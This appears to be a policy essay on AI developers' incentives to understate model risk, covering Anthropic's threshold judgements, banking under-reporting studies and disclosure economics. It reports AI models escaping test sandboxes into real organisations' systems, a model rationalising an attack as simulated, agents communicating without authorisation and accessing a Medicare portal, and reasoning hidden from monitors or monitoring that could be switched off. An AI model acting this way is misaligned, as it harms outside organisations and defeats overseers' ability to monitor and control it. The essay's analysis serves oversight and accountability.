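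The answer also depends on whose losses the assessor counts. If she includes harm to the public and puts L at 10,000, the cut-off for the long pause falls to about 0.03, so she would stop the company for even a small chance of danger. Safety staff might reason this way and resist colleagues who think only of the company, but concern for the public can also be a reason to avoid a pause. Karnofsky believed that a pause by Anthropic alone would probably be bad for the world as well, which gave him a reason unrelated to profit to avoid triggering one. A pause commitment depends on assessors who are willing to trigger it, so it may fail if they think that doing so would be harmful.

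### Room for judgement

The formula takes p as given, but pressure can also affect how an assessor arrives at p, and deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold involves a lot of judgment that pressure can influence.

Some understatement of risk comes from how a developer words its threshold. AI R&D-4, the research threshold that Anthropic dropped in February 2026, covered models able to "fully automate" the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 stressed that a model could do most of such a researcher's short tasks and still fall well below this threshold. That is a fair reading of "fully", but it means a model could take over much of the job before Anthropic had to report that it had crossed the threshold.

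A company can also reword a threshold that is already in use. Anthropic's rewritten policy had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help for people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that Anthropic redefined CB-2 in version 3.3. The earlier description focused on helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but from ConductAtlas' summary it looks more like a higher threshold. Anthropic made the change when it no longer had a pause commitment to avoid triggering.

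Results also depend on how hard the testers try. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. A tester who used only the standard scaffold would have concluded that the model fell short of 40 hours of expert work on this task.

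Deadlines can affect the tests too. Anthropic disclosed that its staff, "under time pressure", had used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that was testing the model. It saw no significant risk in this case, but warned that teams in a hurry may accept code they do not fully understand.

Anthropic's old policy put the burden of proof on the company, but how hard that burden was to meet in practice depended on what Anthropic accepted as showing that a model was below a threshold.

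### The staff survey of Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests that Anthropic used to rule out the AI R&D-4 threshold. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey in which it asked sixteen of its technical staff whether, within three months, better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

Eleven of the sixteen said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the last five. Several of them had also given answers that were hard to reconcile with this view, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the system card, all five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. Anthropic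 reported the result as none out of sixteen.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined this survey because Anthropic relied on it again in its first Risk Report. METR saw the questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, and learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question about the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought an accurate summary would be that fifteen people put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up and one did not answer. It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

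METR's larger objection was that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who saw a 45 percent chance that the model could soon replace a researcher would therefore have counted towards ruling the threshold out. METR suggested adding an option such as less than 1 percent, or letting people write in any figure.

The wording also gave staff some idea of the answer the company expected. Anthropic named the safety level at stake in the survey's title, and told respondents in the first line that it would use their answers to rule that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this a minor problem, along with Anthropic's decision to contact only the five people whose answers implied more risk, and had no reason to think that anyone had put strong pressure on them. But because Anthropic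 did not go back to the other eleven, it could correct only the mistakes that made the model look more dangerous.

Anthropic also changed whom it surveyed. Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of its models, while this one included people from general research channels and maintenance roles. Anthropic argued that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but acknowledged that people with less experience of a model are worse judges of it.

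METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based that view largely on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original Risk Report. Soon after the release, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing protections, but that its process was breaking down and was not on track to get the right answer for Opus 5. He also thought that every other company's system was worse.

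The survey was weak evidence, but the threat of a pause is unlikely to be why Anthropic did not declare that its model had crossed AI R&D-4, because crossing would not have required a pause. Anthropic would have needed only ASL-3 security, which it said it already had, and a written case about misalignment. It had already promised to write reports of that kind for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of whether a model had crossed. Declaring a crossing would therefore have added almost no formal requirements. Perhaps Anthropic's staff believed that the model was below the threshold, as METR did.

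Anthropic had less reason to hide its doubts because it was going to write the report anyway, which may help to explain why the system card is so frank. Anthropic wrote that its case for ruling out the threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and that models in the near future could very probably cross it.

### The weapons thresholds

CBRN-4 is a better test of Karnofsky's claim, because he expected crossing that threshold to force a pause or something close to it. The pause commitment was still in effect when Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. The company admitted that this conclusion was "less clear" than it would have liked.

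The evidence was mixed. Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to pass the lower threshold on all six tasks in a computational biology set, and it beat human experts on another biology test. In one trial, 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology spent up to 20 hours planning new biological procedures. Those who had the model scored about twice as high as those who had only the internet, but the expert graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

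In another trial, experts used the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical failures out of a possible eighteen. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 failures would be an important sign of growing capability. By its report on Opus 4.6, it had lowered this threshold to 1.8, after further analysis and advice from experts. It said the new threshold better reflected the difficulties people would have in a real laboratory.

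The change did not alter the result for Opus 4.6, because its users averaged 6.6 failures. But users of the previous model, Opus 4.5, had averaged 5.6, only 1.1 from the old line and 3.8 from the new one. The trend is hard to read because participants had four days with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. Anthropic may have been right about what matters in a laboratory. Even so, it moved the line away from its models when they were getting close to it and crossing it would have been very expensive. Of the published decisions, this one comes closest to what Karnofsky described, though it does not show why Anthropic made it.

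OpenAI's precautionary High rating of GPT-5.3-Codex fits the formula, though it looks at first like a counterexample. The formula predicts that a developer will be cautious when a high rating costs it little, and OpenAI's disputed reading of its framework lowered that cost by sparing the company the safeguards against misalignment. A company can thus be candid about a rating and still save money through its interpretation of what the rating requires.

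### After Anthropic dropped the pause commitment

If the pause commitment had been discouraging Anthropic from declaring threshold crossings, the company should have found it easier to declare them after February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expected this effect once assessors no longer faced "excessive/unreasonable self-imposed consequences" for reaching certain conclusions.

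Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the new policy. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the model's system card, the company put less weight on whether a model had crossed a particular threshold and more on its overall judgement of the risk. It thought Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. *CB Threat Models*, another of the summaries, adds that Anthropic considered the remaining risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible". This was franker than a plain yes or no, but it committed Anthropic to little, because the company had had protections against this danger in place since May 2025.

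Saying that a model had reached CB-2 would have been a more significant admission, and Anthropic did not make it that spring or summer. In June it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, though it called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It also thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In July, Anthropic again found that Claude Opus 5 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and kept its existing biological safeguards. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the September decision, found that most of the case rested on exercises in which people worked with the model and found its strategic judgement and technical guidance inadequate. Conclusions from such exercises depend heavily on who takes part and how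 hard they push the model.

Anthropic declared its models over the lower weapons threshold and under the higher one, both before and after it dropped the pause commitment. This is weak evidence that the commitment had distorted little, because other things changed too. The models became considerably more capable over the same months, which by itself should have produced more threshold crossings. Anthropic had also replaced its old weapons thresholds with new ones and then reworded CB-2. If these changes made the threshold harder to reach, they could have hidden a greater willingness to report risk. A CB-2 finding would also have been unwelcome even without a pause, because it would have alarmed customers and regulators and made it harder to explain why the safeguards had not changed.

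This comparison can't be made for AI research, because Anthropic had removed the AI R&D-4 threshold and never had to say whether Mythos 5 or Opus 5 had crossed it. Anthropic reported only that Opus 5 was below the much higher threshold that remained.

A better test would hold the model fixed. Researchers could give two groups of assessors the same file on Opus 4.6, tell one group that crossing the risk threshold would mean a pause and the other that it would mean a public report, and compare their answers. Economists have done something similar with banks.

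### What banks do

Regulators make banks hold capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses, in proportion to the risks they take. Outsiders can't easily measure those risks at a large bank because it is too complicated, so regulators let the bank use its own risk models. The risk estimate the bank reports therefore determines how much capital it must hold, and reporting a lower estimate saves it money.

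For trading, the number is called value-at-risk. At the 99 percent level, it is a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Regulators call any larger daily loss an exception. Under the international Basel rules, the bank multiplies its reported value-at-risk by three to get its capital requirement. If it has too many exceptions over a year, the multiplier rises, up to four.

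In a simplified, invented example, an honest bank reports $100 million of risk and must hold $300 million in capital. A dishonest bank with the same risks reports $70 million and holds $210 million. If ten exceptions later expose it, its multiplier rises from three to four and it must hold $280 million, which is still less than the honest bank holds. Regulators will also supervise it more closely, but only later, when the bank may find it easier to raise money.

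Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks respond to this temptation. They collected reported value-at-risk and exceptions for some of the largest banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013, giving 497 observations that each cover one bank in one quarter. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate bank should average 0.63 exceptions per quarter. The banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period, close to the expected rate, but they averaged only 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 1.52 during the crisis years of 2007–2009.

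The main test was whether banks had more exceptions after their capital fell. A bank short of capital finds it expensive to raise more, so it gains more from reporting a low number. Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, a typical-sized movement, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, which is more than twice the average. They compared each bank with itself over time and allowed for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter.

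The strength of this design is that taking more risk should not produce more exceptions. A bank with riskier trades should report a higher value-at-risk, and its losses should still exceed that number one day in a hundred. If exceptions keep happening more often than that, the reported number was too low. The bank could have understated its risk by accident, though, and a crisis could reduce its capital and make its models less accurate at the same time.

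To deal with this, the economists used a threshold in the regulations. Banks with up to four exceptions in the past year are in a green zone, and those with five to nine are in a yellow zone. A bank that has just entered the yellow zone already faces many of the consequences of extra scrutiny, so it has less to lose from under-reporting than one still trying to stay green. The quality of its models should not drop at the fifth exception. Yet banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it.

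The effect of low capital was also stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed accurate numbers. The banks seem to have used their freedom to choose assumptions. When markets have been volatile, a bank should report a higher value-at-risk, but banks with little capital raised theirs less than other banks did.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, come closer to the experiment with two groups of assessors. They looked at loan syndicates, in which several banks lend to the same borrower, and found that banks with less capital reported lower estimates of the risk. Because the borrower is the same, differences between borrowers cannot explain this.

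These results make Karnofsky's account more believable. In banking, even professional risk assessors who use formal models and are supervised by regulators report less risk when the consequences of reporting it become more expensive. AI developers differ from banks in ways that could make understatement more or less likely. A bank's losses expose a low estimate within months, while a developer that underestimates a weapons risk may never find out, or may find out only after a disaster, so understatement is safer for the developer. But developers sometimes publish long explanations of their borderline calls, which give critics more to work with than a single number, and some of their assessors joined because they were worried about AI.

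A developer can also amend its pause commitment instead of understating risk, whereas a bank cannot abolish its capital requirement. The banking evidence does not imply that attaching consequences to reported risk is a mistake. Begley and colleagues concluded that regulators need to get truthful reports from banks as well as set the right requirements. They did not suggest that banks would be safer if capital requirements did not depend on risk.

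### Smaller consequences and outside judges

Companies do report threshold crossings when they can manage the consequences. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without proof that its model was dangerous, and both it and OpenAI have since treated other models as having crossed a threshold while admitting they were unsure. These cases show that a promise to act on risk doesn't have to corrupt the risk assessment. They also fit the decision rule, because the companies were cautious when their safeguards were ready and caution required little sacrifice.

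A company could reduce the pressure to understate risk by dividing one large consequence into several smaller ones. A first warning might lead to a public report, a second might lead to restricting the model to vetted customers, and only strong evidence would lead to a pause. Staff would then have less reason to resist the early warnings, though they would still have strong reason to resist the last one. A company could also require a safeguard whatever the assessors find, as Anthropic did with its reports on sabotage. That works for a report, but a company cannot pause for every model just to avoid arguing about which ones are dangerous.

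Begley and colleagues cite a related idea from the economics of law enforcement. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that offenders may report themselves if the penalty for doing so is smaller than the penalty for being caught. For an AI developer, this would mean that admitting a crossing led to a manageable delay, while concealing one led to something much worse if someone discovered it. The arrangement works only if someone has a fair chance of discovering the concealment.

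That is an argument for giving the decision, or at least the estimate of p, to someone outside the company. An outside assessor has no model to sell, and METR did find faults in the survey that readers of the system card could not have seen. But METR received the supporting material for its review on 6 March, about a month after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so it was checking a decision already made. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review. It did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow the company redactions but no veto.

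Outside reviewers have incentives of their own, too. Besides the wish to be invited back, Karnofsky mentions a less obvious conflict in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Many Anthropic employees share social circles with AI safety researchers and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to review the company. He also worries about the opposite problem, that a reviewer might be unreasonable and the company could not easily respond in public because the details are secret. For these reasons, Anthropic initially required outside review only at a very high level of capability, though it said it was aiming for regular reviews sooner.

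Removing the consequence altogether, as Anthropic largely did, may make staff feel freer to say what they know, but it also gives the company less reason to investigate risks. A company has a practical reason to pay for a difficult test if the result could change what it does. If it is going to release the model anyway, a year-long laboratory trial does little more than make its report better informed.

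Karnofsky responds that outsiders will compare different companies' reports, and that a company with a poor one will feel pressure to improve it. He concedes that nothing in the text of Anthropic's policy forces a Risk Report to be good. METR thought the first report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. That is not a fair test of the new policy, because Anthropic had collected the main evidence, a survey, under the old one. But Anthropic chose to reuse the survey when it no longer risked having to pause.

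### Arguing that a model is safe

Whether a developer understates risk may depend on the form of the document as well as the consequences of disclosure. A safety case is a structured, auditable argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. Regulators in some other industries require one. Safety cases are attractive because they put the burden of proof on the company to show that its product is safe.

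Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks that writing a safety case would be bad for researchers' judgement in practice, because researchers told to argue that a model is safe start with that conclusion and look for support. He would prefer them to analyse the risk and collect evidence that could reveal danger, especially since he expects companies to go ahead even when they can't make a convincing case. The staff survey shows how this can happen on a small scale. Anthropic asked its employees about capabilities it did not expect to see, and then questioned the ones who had seen them.

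Joshua Clymer, a researcher who has worked on safety cases, expects them to be useful mostly because writing them makes people think more clearly. When he tried to write one, he had to consider failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur once millions of people use a model. Someone who only had to report test results might never have thought of them.

Karnofsky is glad that a Risk Report, unlike a safety case, does not have to start from the premise that the company has met a standard. But he also helped write Anthropic's report defending its ASL-3 safeguards, which did start from that premise, and he found the work useful. He and his colleagues had to gather information from many parts of the company, which gave them a better idea of where the protections were weakest. Since then, when someone has proposed changing the safeguards, colleagues have often pointed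 out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

Advocacy does less damage when someone is assigned to argue the other side. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's specialist teams wrote a report on what the model could do, and a separate group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, criticised it. This is a sensible arrangement, but the people who made the final decision had a stake in the result. They were the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who would have had to deal with the consequences of a pause.

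## What happens when a developer says its safeguards fall short?

Once a developer has assessed a model, it has to decide how much of the result to publish. Admitting that its safeguards fall short can lose it customers and bring lawsuits, which gives it a reason to say little. But according to a well-known argument in economics, nearly every company will disclose its results if outsiders assume the worst about any company that says nothing.

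### Why silence can count as bad news

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) developed the argument for the case where sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it. Suppose an auditor has scored the safeguards of three AI developers, giving A 90 points, B 60 and C 30. Customers know the three scores but not which company has which. A company can publish its audit or keep it private but cannot forge one.

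If all three stay silent, customers can only assume that each has the average score of 60. A publishes because its score of 90 is higher than that. Customers then know that any company still silent is B or C, and rate it at 45. B's true score is higher than 45, so B publishes too. Only C is left, so customers can infer that its score is 30, and C gains nothing by staying silent.

Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, nobody would need a law to make AI developers disclose their shortfalls.

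Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that unravelling stops early when outsiders don't know whether a developer has any evidence. Suppose there are sixty developers, and half have never tested their safeguards and cannot prove that they haven't. Of the thirty that have, ten score 90, ten score 60 and ten score 30. The untested developers would also average 60 if tested. The developers that score 90 or 60 publish their results, and those that score 30 stay silent. Outsiders can't tell these ten from the thirty that never tested, so they rate every silent developer at 52.5, and each of the ten gains 22.5 points by staying silent. If only six of the sixty were untested and the rest were split evenly among the three scores, the rating for silent developers would fall to 37.5. Silence therefore protects a developer less as outsiders grow more confident that it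 has tested its safeguards.

In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), Robert Verrecchia considered what happens when publishing is costly, for instance because rivals can learn from it. If publishing costs the equivalent of 20 points in the earlier example of A, B and C, A still publishes, because 90 less 20 leaves 70, which is better than the average of 60. B would be left with 40 if it published, but can get 45 by staying silent alongside C. Customers then know that one of the silent companies is mediocre and the other poor, but not which is which.

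A developer may well not know about its own weakest safeguards. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched its old test transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a security failure on 21 July, and only then learned that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's disclosure also made it riskier for other developers to stay silent, because outsiders could now ask any of them whether it had checked its own transcripts. Anthropic urged other laboratories to do so.

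Publishing can also do harm, because an exact account of a weak filter helps people who want to get past it, and an exact account of training helps competitors. Developers therefore redact their reports, sometimes for good reasons, and outsiders can't easily tell when the reason is embarrassment. METR negotiated a partial remedy for its November review of Anthropic's work on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Readers then know that the evidence exists, a fact that Dye's silent companies conceal.

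The basic argument also assumes that outsiders can check what a company publishes and that they care about it. Outsiders can check an audit score, but a rating such as "low risk" is a judgement, and two companies could give the same rating to very different dangers. A firm that buys a coding assistant may not pay less for it after learning that the developer's contractors had used the model without filters. If customers don't penalise companies for staying silent, companies have little reason to disclose.

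### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has disclosed a good deal in its Risk Reports and related assessments. In February 2026, it rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) agreed, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. Its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In the spring, Anthropic still called the risk very low, but higher than before. On 14 August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to "low".

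Anthropic reaches this rating by dividing the risk into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each kind, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm that would follow, and the share of that harm its protections would fail to prevent, then adds the results to get the total expected harm. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this sum is correct by definition, but nobody knows how to measure most of its inputs. He also points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, and he leans towards "medium".

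According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic raised the rating to allow for more uncertainty after models had misbehaved in security tests, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic had one of its own models, Mythos 5, review the draft with access to internal messages and documents, and the review showed that senior people had argued both ways. It also called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an important incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them with the report. A model's review of its maker is weak evidence about risk, but the public would not have known about the disagreement without it.

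Anthropic's more serious admission was that it had not run its biological weapons classifiers on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. This lasted from May 2025, when it introduced the classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but in many cases too loosely to stop even someone with basic skills who wanted to build a known weapon. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked, so no reviewer was alerted.

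When Anthropic discovered this, it used another model to search every message people had sent in the period. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the model. Staff read the 62 and a sample of the tests and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk. But it also concluded that similar problems it did not know about were now more likely, and it retroactively raised its February rating for this danger from "very low" to "low".

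Anthropic's old policy, which committed it not to deploy models without adequate safeguards, was in force for about nine of the eleven months. The company had said throughout that its ASL-3 protections were active. An outsider who compared the policy with the public record would have found nothing wrong, and Anthropic's first Risk Report did not consider the contractor platforms.

Anthropic had already closed the gap when it published the August report, and the report did not cause a general slowdown. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), like most of the press coverage, gave more attention to the misalignment rating than to the missing filters. The other main news was an unreleased model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that staff were using heavily. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review but had not.

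METR reviewed two sections. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much more access for its November review of automated research, and its conclusion was less reassuring. It agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in mid-July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automation. Anthropic had said its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. A doubling is also one of the tests for the "highly capable" models that Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances.

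The August report made at least one sceptic think better of Anthropic. Mowshowitz had doubted that Risk Reports would be worth much, and was surprised that the company revealed so much it could have kept to itself. He had already assumed that it was making mistakes at least this bad. In the theory's terms, he had treated silence as bad news, so the admission did little to lower his opinion of the company. But he had expected stronger arguments for low risk, and came away slightly more worried.

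### Reasoning that developers can no longer read

OpenAI made a different kind of admission when it said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Current models usually write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. Developers read these steps, mostly with the help of other models, to catch deception or attempts to get around restrictions. This safeguard works only if the steps reflect what the model is going to do.

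Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed damage to the same safeguard. In some training runs, the company had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for what they wrote in their reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. It had also been creating training exercises faster than it could check them for flaws, and its reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms. Anthropic rebuilt the system and set new technical limits to prevent the accidental training.

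Neither company could fix this kind of shortfall by switching a filter back on. If a model's written reasoning has become less informative, the developer is also less able to find out what else has gone wrong. A rating based on the absence of suspicious reasoning then deserves less confidence, even if the monitoring results have not changed. Mowshowitz also quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that its monitoring left out some internal use in ways that a sufficiently aware model could predict, and that there were simple ways to turn the monitoring off.

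### Break-ins during tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during three security tests run with an outside partner and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The company found the incidents by searching about 141,000 test runs.

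In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its earlier search had missed. The set contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that this search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The outside review was useful even before METR published anything, because preparing for it exposed the missing transcripts.

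Anthropic changed its practices within weeks. It had mainly relied on each test environment being configured correctly, and had usually checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now runs a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards must agree to keep tests off the internet by default, have the model probe the test environment for weaknesses first, and monitor each run as it happens. They must also phrase limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. Anthropic paused some tests and training while it put these measures in place.

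US Representative Greg Casar led a letter of questions to Anthropic on 10 August, and the company answered two weeks later. Casar (2026) called the answers insufficient because Anthropic had not released its logs. It also had not said how often models used inside the company had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year, or whether anyone had warned it beforehand. Casar was also troubled by one of Anthropic's admissions. Mythos 5 had recognised that publishing a certain software package would be an attack if its environment were real, and had then persuaded itself that the environment was a simulation.

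Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed over the summer. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, in a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. Calvin says it later backed away from this claim. In its post of 31 August, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were not only operational failures, and named two alignment failures: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A company can therefore disclose an incident promptly and still understate its significance.

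### The Medicare portal

OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later.

A delay like this matters because the owner of a system can do things the developer can't, such as checking what the agent saw or changed, preserving its own logs, resetting passwords and warning the people whose records are involved. OpenAI may have needed time to establish what had happened, but it could have told the government that it was still investigating.

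Dye's condition explains why a company can safely wait. In August nobody in Canberra knew that OpenAI had anything to report, so its silence revealed nothing. The law added little pressure. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but most of its definition of such an incident concerns death, injury or catastrophe, and it does not require developers to inform foreign governments.

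Anthropic began its search on 23 July and published the results a week later, which looks faster than OpenAI, but the earliest of those three break-ins had gone unnoticed since April. Anthropic found the overlooked transcripts of the fourth in August and announced it on 9 September, which is not obviously quicker than OpenAI. Anthropic says it has notified all the affected parties, but its account of the search does not give the dates of those notifications.

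### What an admission can cost

American courts generally don't let a plaintiff prove negligence by pointing to a repair the company made after the injury, because that would discourage repairs. They do let plaintiffs quote the company's own statements against it. A developer therefore takes on less legal risk by fixing a gap in its safeguards than by describing it.

An admission also shows when the company knew about a gap, so if that gap later does harm, the company can no longer claim ignorance. As Casar's letter recounts, OpenAI acknowledged in its August report on the Hugging Face break-in that one of its teams had noticed in late May that models were communicating without authorisation, and that nobody had escalated it. In November, California's attorney general alleged in his suit that OpenAI had missed signs of its agents' escape. His office would probably have looked for such signs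 anyway, but OpenAI's admission gave it a good place to start.

If only companies with bad news faced these costs, outsiders could still infer the bad news from a company's silence, as they do with C in the first example. But they would not know which safeguard had failed or who was exposed, and those details are usually the valuable part of the disclosure for safety. Liability also gives companies less reason to investigate. In Dye's example, a developer gains by testing because it can publish a good result and hide a bad one. If a bad result creates a legal duty to act or a record that a court can demand, the company may prefer not to test.

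Anthropic took on further duties when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest initial public offering on record. A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the main risks to its business in a prospectus. Investors who lose money can sue if the prospectus contained a material false statement or left out something needed to keep it from being misleading, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

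In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, as reported in Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). It said this might hurt their returns. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause in that situation.

Such a warning conveys less than a Risk Report. Any AI developer would include it, whether its safeguards were excellent or poor, because leaving it out is dangerous and including it has almost no downside, so readers can't use it to tell A from C.

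Still, securities law can force developers to be more precise. Federal appeals judges in California have let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook for describing a risk as something that might happen when, the investors said, it already had. A developer that knows of a serious gap in its safeguards therefore takes a legal risk if it tells investors only that gaps are possible. Anthropic had disclosed its missing filters and its four break-ins before the listing, which makes it harder for shareholders to claim that it hid them.

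The law is more tolerant of complete silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that under the main rule against securities fraud, investors can sue over half-truths but not over pure omissions. A voluntary report with many judgements about catastrophic risk gives a company many chances to state a half-truth, so lawyers at a listed company will be tempted to shorten it or to replace a specific admission with a general warning. They will have another reason if the share price drops sharply after a candid report, since that often leads to a lawsuit.

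### What staff can say

Employees usually know about a shortfall before anyone else, and they have reasons to keep it quiet. Many own shares and like their colleagues, and they may believe their company is more careful than its rivals. An employee who honestly estimated how long the company would delay a model for safety might make the company sound reckless, even if no other company would wait longer. Safety researchers outside the companies can also be reluctant to discuss how long companies would wait, because they worry that describing low standards will make people accept them. As a result, both groups may say more publicly about what a careful company would do than about what companies are likely to do.

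Contracts can add to this reluctance. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back such shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company dropped the term and released most former employees from it.

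SB 53 now forbids developers from stopping or punishing employees who tell the authorities, or a manager who can investigate, that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give whoever used it monthly updates, and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who happens to find a disabled filter might not qualify.

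Federal securities law reaches further in some ways. Companies may not use a contract to stop people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in larger cases. Since Anthropic's listing, its employees have also had the protection against retaliation that staff of public companies get when they report suspected fraud on shareholders. These rules do little for an employee who thinks Anthropic is taking an unacceptable risk if the prospectus describes that risk accurately, because the employee has no fraud to report.

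Some who disagree leave instead. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI were heading straight for self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives, according to myportal.gr's *Η Anthropic απέτρεψε απόπειρα χρήσης της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the system card for Astra, left soon afterwards. He said that the companies were not being nearly careful enough, and that changing rules and laws would not be enough without a change of culture. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thinks Robinson's complaint, which concerns ordinary care, carries extra weight because Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction.

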